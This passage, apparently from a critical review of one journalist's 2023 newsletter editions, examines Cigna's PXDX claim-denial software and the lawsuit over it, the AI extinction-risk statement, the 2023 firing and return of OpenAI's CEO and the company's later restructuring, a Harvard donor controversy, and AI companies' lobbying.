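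ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had explained the system that March in an article with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Insurance laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Processing a rejection could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician working for Cigna, and his team drew up a list of procedures and the illnesses for which the company would accept each one. Software compared every relevant claim with the list and marked the mismatches for denial. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, which one former Cigna doctor said takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

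In 2014, Cigna was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid for every such test without review. In an internal presentation, officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged that patients might have to pay more themselves. Cigna added the test to the list.

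Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a PXDX denial for a $350 blood test that had shown he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the decision because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, which he was unlikely to have without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

### Where the edition's figures came from

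The first of Biddle's three figures for PXDX was the estimated 1.2 seconds that "the technology" spent reviewing each claim. In ProPublica's article, 1.2 seconds is the average time that Cigna's doctors spent on each case. Clarkson Law Firm's *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) also attributes the time to the doctors, citing ProPublica. Biddle's wording leaves out the doctors, who were legally responsible for the review.

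The second figure, 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, comes from the same internal documents and is sound. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. However, Biddle wrongly called them "pre-approved claims". PXDX dealt with bills that arrived after treatment, for services that did not need approval in advance. Biddle may have got the word "pre-approved" from Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), which used it the day after the lawsuit.

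Biddle's third figure, that Cigna later overturned roughly 80 percent of the denials that customers appealed, is about requests for approval before treatment in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, not about PXDX. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people on the federal program for older and disabled Americans. In a second article, ProPublica traces the figure to a May 2023 letter from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Patients appealed about one in five of those denials, and about 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. Rodgers suggested that PXDX might be producing similar mistakes, but only "if these figures are at all illustrative".

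The denials that people appeal may not be typical of all denials. One Cigna document estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, and those people probably have stronger cases than the rest. A high success rate on appeal would be a good reason to check the other denials, but it would not mean that 80 percent of all denials were wrong.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna told ProPublica that its reviews happen after treatment and therefore "do not result in any denials of care". Biddle answered that medical bills can bankrupt Americans and make them afraid to seek care, and cited the experience of Biddle's husband, a physician who often treats people whose illnesses have gone untreated for years. Such bills can discourage people from getting the next test, although a few hundred dollars for a vitamin test will rarely cause a bankruptcy. The untreated patients Biddle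 described were often uninsured or underinsured, so their problems go well beyond PXDX.

In a longer defense on its website, Cigna said that PXDX covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94 percent of the claims reviewed were paid automatically, and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also said that most patients would owe nothing extra after a denial, because providers in its network should not bill them for it, and that any savings went to the employers and other clients who paid for the health plans. None of this contradicts the 300,000 denials. If PXDX also denied 6 percent of claims in those two months, it handled about 5 million.

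Cigna also insisted that PXDX involves no AI, machine learning or algorithms. It is probably right about the first two, since nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the software learned from data or did more than look up codes on a list that people had written. But its claim that PXDX involves no algorithms, which Cigna (2025) repeated in court, is hard to take seriously. An algorithm is a set of steps for reaching a result, and comparing two codes and rejecting claims when they don't match is a simple example. Still, Biddle's "AI apocalypse" begins with software that most engineers would not call AI.

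The lawsuit has since lost most of its original plaintiffs. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, who started it, had two ultrasounds because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and received bills of $198 and $525 after Cigna refused to pay. Her lawyers alleged that PXDX had denied the claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PXDX denial comes with a particular letter and that Kisting-Leung had received none. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted this for her and two of the other five plaintiffs, who had offered no evidence against it. Patients evidently find it hard to tell whether software or a doctor denied their claims.

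Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, Courthouse News reported. But he let the remaining plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was necessary, and Drozd thought it was not enough that "a medical director pushes the button". At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so he did not decide whether Cigna had done what they alleged.

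Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial was set for November 30, 2027.

### The argument against the extinction statement

Biddle used the Cigna case to attack a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023 with several hundred signatures. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among the signatories, Biddle named OpenAI head Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

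Biddle argues roughly that AI and similar software are already hurting people in undramatic ways, and that warnings about extinction draw attention away from this. The people who issue these warnings are making money from the technology. Biddle also argues that the warnings rest partly on an illusion that technology will start to act alone, when people decide what it does.

Biddle made the argument again that December in *How Big Tech is buying influence in academia*, which summarized an investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine into Habsora, a system the Israeli military was using to choose targets in Gaza. Current and former officers told +972 that Habsora could recommend targets "almost automatically", much faster than people could, and that as a result the military had targeted far more buildings than in any earlier war. Biddle wrote that people should worry about AI that was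 already helping to kill thousands and not let "tales of some future apocalypse" distract them.

Habsora is a much better example than PXDX, because the harm is large enough to compare with a catastrophe. But it is harder to say how much of it the AI caused. In its investigation, +972 also blamed commanders, who had authorized more strikes on non-military targets and accepted more civilian deaths than before. The Israeli military said Habsora made recommendations to human analysts, who then identified the targets themselves.

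The best supported part of Biddle's argument is that AI was already doing harm. Reid's six days in jail are enough to establish it, and the Cigna case is not the best evidence on insurers. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, from May 2026, summarizes an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva on software that predicts when a patient should leave a rehabilitation facility. Insurers then reportedly stop paying on the predicted date. American regulators must approve software that hospitals use to treat patients, but usually nobody vets the software that insurers use to decide whether to pay. Oliva wants it reviewed for safety before insurers may use it. Still, Biddle went too far in calling denied claims "precisely the kind of existential threat" to worry about. Millions of unfair bills would be a serious injustice, but they would not endanger the human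 species, and they are not evidence about whether something else might.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction in a 2025 article in the journal *PNAS*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. They then rated their concern about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

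This is strong evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI risk makes ordinary readers worry less about others. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. Biddle's complaint in December was mainly that the statement drew attention away from researchers who had spent their careers on bias and other present risks. That attention depends on what editors publish and whom lawmakers invite to testify, which a survey of readers does not measure. Biden's executive order, issued five months after the statement, offers Biddle some support. It required testing for models that might help someone build a biological weapon, but only a report on police use of facial recognition. The order did also address present risks in a section on civil rights.

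Biddle's point about profit applies to some of the signatories. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and Altman's lobbying over the EU's AI Act is a fair reason to be suspicious of his public support for regulation. But many signatories were academics, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Hinton had left Google that same month so that he could speak freely about the risks. It was inaccurate to describe the signatories in general as people who "help run" technology companies. Even when signatories had a financial interest, that was a reason to check their claims, and Biddle did not examine the argument that AI could cause extinction.

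The remaining premise is that, in Biddle's words, "tech does not act alone". Biddle's examples support this. A detective swore to the affidavit against Reid, Cigna's managers wrote the list and its doctors signed the denials, and Israeli commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept. The July edition also introduced Caitlin Thompson's Coda investigation of a tool that child welfare workers in New Mexico used when deciding whether to remove children from their homes. The agency meant well and was short of staff, but in some cases the tool tipped the decision, with grave effects for the children. Looking for the people behind a system is a good way to find out who is responsible for it. But their involvement is no reason to rule out extinction, since people also decide to build nuclear weapons, which could still kill most of humanity.

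Biddle also made the claim only about the present and "the foreseeable future", while people who warn of extinction mostly worry about later systems that could act with much less human direction.

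## OpenAI's board, Harvard's donor and the political influence of AI companies

OpenAI's board fired its CEO, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, but he had the job back four days later. Biddle had already singled him out among the signatories of the extinction statement. At the end of the month, Biddle's *For OpenAI's CEO, the rules don't apply* defended the directors who had fired him.

### Why a nonprofit board could fire Altman

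OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled that company. According to OpenAI (2019), investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

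OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the board, according to The Fletcher School.

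In November 2023, four of the board's six members removed the other two, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. In the board's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it hard for the board to do its job.

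After employees threatened to leave en masse and Microsoft offered Altman a job, the board relented. Altman and Bret Taylor, former co-head of the software company Salesforce, then told staff that the new board would consist of Taylor, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Microsoft would get a non-voting observer.

### Whether the board did its job

Biddle objected to other journalists' use of the phrase "failed coup". OpenAI's board was supposed to hold Altman, the chief executive, to the promise about humanity, and when the directors thought he was breaking it, they "did their job and showed him the door". Biddle wrote that the system failed because its rules apparently stopped applying to Altman, who had helped create them.

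Biddle was right about the word "coup". The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. They also criticized the old board for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond.

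Biddle's explanation of the firing was weaker. The edition reported a "consensus" that the directors thought Altman was building risky technology in pursuit of profit. But the board had said the problem was Altman's lack of candor, and WilmerHale concluded that this was accurate. The firm found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not led to the firing.

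Toner gave the same reason in May 2024. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman appears to accept this, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. Toner also said Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she cowrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with its rival Anthropic's.

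More former insiders testified in the spring of 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI for part of that week in 2023, said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyer told Altman that Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman said he did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who was right.

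Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz talked to more than a hundred people for an investigation of Altman that the New Yorker published in April 2026. They found no single piece of evidence that explained the firing. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they described a long series of smaller deceptions, some trivial, alleged by people around Altman. In one, colleagues thought he was claiming to have been a table tennis champion, but he turned out to be among the worst players in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke.

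Other episodes were about safety, so Biddle's mistake is smaller than WilmerHale's summary suggests. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes the article on an early version of ChatGPT that Microsoft released in India without a required safety review. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting. If directors cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews, they have a safety problem as well as a trust problem. Sutskever seems to have agreed, since he concluded that Altman's behavior did not help create "a safe AGI".

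The New Yorker article also gives reasons to treat the WilmerHale review with some caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The firm's lawyers briefed them, but OpenAI released only a summary. Altman said he believed all the directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but an anonymous person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported that Altman called the article "incendiary". AIChief reported that in the same statement he expressed regret for handling himself badly in a conflict with the old board.

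The rules did formally apply to Altman. The board dismissed him, and he returned only after its members had negotiated a settlement. But the rules could not make employees stay. If most of them had followed Altman to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept full control of a company with hardly anyone in it. That is a more serious flaw than favoritism toward one man, because a popular successor could exploit it too.

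### The women who left the board

Toner and McCauley were the only women on the board, and both lost their seats. Biddle connected this to Google's dismissal of the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and to a pattern of technology companies pushing out women who raise concerns. Biddle admitted not knowing exactly what had happened to the two directors.

Gender does not explain very well who left. Sutskever, who had helped start the process that led to the firing, also lost his seat, while D'Angelo, who had voted with the other three, stayed. Biddle described the result accurately, though. The board went from two women among six members to none among three. Three women joined in March 2024, but by late 2026 the nonprofit had two women among its eleven directors, according to the list in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

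Biddle also regretted the loss of Toner's and McCauley's expertise. OpenAI has since replaced some of it. Its directors now include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

### What investors gained and what the nonprofit kept

Biddle's fear that OpenAI would end up serving its investors proved largely justified. Biddle saw no sign that the new board would prevent this. Part of the evidence was that Taylor, as a Twitter director, had made Musk go through with buying the company. The purchase was good for Twitter's shareholders and, in Biddle's view, terrible for everyone else. But Taylor was doing what directors of an ordinary company owe their shareholders, so this is weak evidence of how he would run a board with a different duty.

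Investors in a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 stipulated that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profit. In a statement around the end of that year, OpenAI said investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI removed the caps and converted the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

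Whether the foundation lost money by this depends on how well OpenAI does. If investors had never reached their caps, the nonprofit's claim to everything above them would have been worth nothing, so 26 percent would be much better. But in 2019 OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If that forecast was right, the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received. In 2025 the foundation made about $41 million in grants, and its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents in grants for every $1,000 it held, although shares are harder to give away than cash.

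The nonprofit foundation kept more control over the company than its financial stake alone would give it. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share preserves this power even if the foundation sells its whole stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

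However, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, considers the settlement better than earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that with such an overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She added that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little.

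That may change somewhat if OpenAI sells shares to the public. It filed preliminary papers in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that it appointed the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its boards the next month. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, the columnist Olson (2026) thought that the newer directors were pressing harder for investor returns and that there was little chance of another dramatic firing. The safety committee's power to stop a release could still matter a great deal, but the 2023 board also had strong powers on paper and lost the first time it used them against Altman.

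### Joan Donovan's complaint against Harvard

In early December 2023, about a week after the OpenAI edition, Biddle wrote about the influence of technology money on universities. Joan Donovan, who studied how disinformation and extremism spread on social media, had led a research project at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government until that summer. She had since filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Department of Education and the Massachusetts attorney general, alleging that Harvard had pushed her out to protect Meta's interests.

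In December 2021 the family foundation of Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, pledged $500 million to Harvard for a university-wide center to study AI. Donovan was working on a project to publish documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked to show that the company put profit before safety. Donovan left Harvard in 2023, although her contract ran to the end of 2024. None of this is disputed, but Donovan also alleged that she fell out of favor over the Haugen project because of the pledge.

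Harvard said that Donovan did not have faculty status and that no faculty member wanted to oversee her work. Biddle called this "a flimsy defense", because Donovan had worked there since 2018 and had brought in millions of dollars in grants. Those are good reasons to ask why the rule suddenly mattered, but they do not prove that it was a pretext, since a project can lose its faculty sponsor after five years. Harvard and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied the allegations, according to Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities?* (2024).

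Donovan compared Meta's conduct with that of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used their money to get universities to produce research that helped them. Biddle found this apt in a week when fossil fuel executives were attending the UN climate conference in Dubai. The comparison fits the motive better than the method, because tobacco companies paid for studies that cast doubt on the harm their products did, while Donovan accused a university of ending research that might annoy a donor. A university could do that without any request from the donor, if administrators worried about losing the rest of the money.

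Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, which tracks the industry's donations, made a similar point to Marketplace. She said the influence of such funding sometimes shows in which views people stop expressing. She noted that members of Congress often ask Harvard's experts how to regulate technology, so a large gift for AI research creates a conflict of interest even if nobody gives orders. That is a good reason for universities to publish the terms of such gifts. But Paul spoke of "the silencing of Joan Donovan" as if Donovan's allegation had been proven, and neither the size of the pledge nor the timing of Donovan's departure proves it.

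### Altman in Europe and OpenAI in California

In the July 2023 edition on Cigna, Biddle accused Altman of more direct influence. Altman had been touring the world to meet heads of state and regulators. A week after he visited the EU, Biddle wrote, the AI Act "had been watered down to suit his company’s best interests". Biddle did not say what OpenAI had requested or which clause had changed.

Biddle was right that OpenAI wanted a weaker law, but probably wrong about what Altman's visit achieved. The company had lobbied for one well before his tour. TIME magazine reported in June 2023, from documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems like its GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that carries heavy duties. The draft that the European Parliament adopted that June instead gave the makers of such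 systems a separate set of duties, which suited OpenAI. However, two parliamentary committees had approved that approach on May 11, before the tour reached Europe, and bigger companies, including Google and Microsoft, had also lobbied to lighten the burden on large AI developers.

SB 53, a 2025 California bill, required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In a letter to the governor's office, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's AI code of practice. The request became public while legislators were still working on the bill. Companies have a legitimate interest in not having to satisfy several governments separately. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, a three-person nonprofit,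 argued that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. The governor signed the law at the end of September.

By then a sheriff's deputy had interrupted Calvin's dinner to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded, among other things, all his private communications about SB 53, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it wanted to know whether competitors were backing Encode. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But messages about a state bill have little to do with who funds Encode, and Encode says Musk does not fund it. Tyler Johnston, who runs another small watchdog group, said OpenAI had in effect asked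 him for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

Calvin called this intimidation. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn’t seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Answering a subpoena is a far greater burden for a group with three employees than sending one is for OpenAI, though the subpoenas do not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October 2025 that it had heard nothing more.

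Altman had been publicly asking for regulation. Farrow and Marantz, citing former officials, say he also urged the Biden administration to go further than its executive order on AI, and that his position changed once Trump took office. As thezvi notes, the New Yorker article also covers the funding of Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against strict AI laws. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among its main donors. Brockman's donations are personal, so OpenAI can say it isn't spending the money.

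### Whether chatbot users can protest

In the "black box" essay, Biddle saw "no signs of cohesion" among the users of AI products and blamed the secrecy of the systems. But social media systems were secret too, and when Facebook deleted posts about Jose Maria Sison, Biddle had to guess how the software worked. People protested anyway, because they could see that their posts were gone and could compare notes with others. Chatbot users can also notice a change without knowing what caused it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model that many people had grown attached to, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users complained.

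Those users were protesting the loss of something they liked, which is the easiest kind of change to notice. Bias is much harder to spot. If a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, each user sees only their own conversation, and nobody sees the pattern. This is a better reason for Biddle's pessimism than the secrecy of the software. Auditors can help by asking a system the same question thousands of times and changing only the name.

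Disclosure laws have made AI companies slightly more transparent. Under SB 53, developers must publish a report when they release or substantially change one of their most advanced models, and must share their assessments of catastrophic risks with the state. Users would not learn from either disclosure why a chatbot gave a particular answer. The disclosures are more useful to organized critics such as Encode, who can check a company's conduct against its published plan.

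People without inside knowledge have also protested. During the 2026 trial, demonstrators against both Musk and Altman regularly stood outside the courthouse in Oakland, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). They carried signs that criticized out-of-touch billionaires for upending ordinary people's lives. The "democratic energy" that Biddle missed in 2023 had not disappeared, but these protesters had much less leverage over OpenAI than the employees who brought Altman back.
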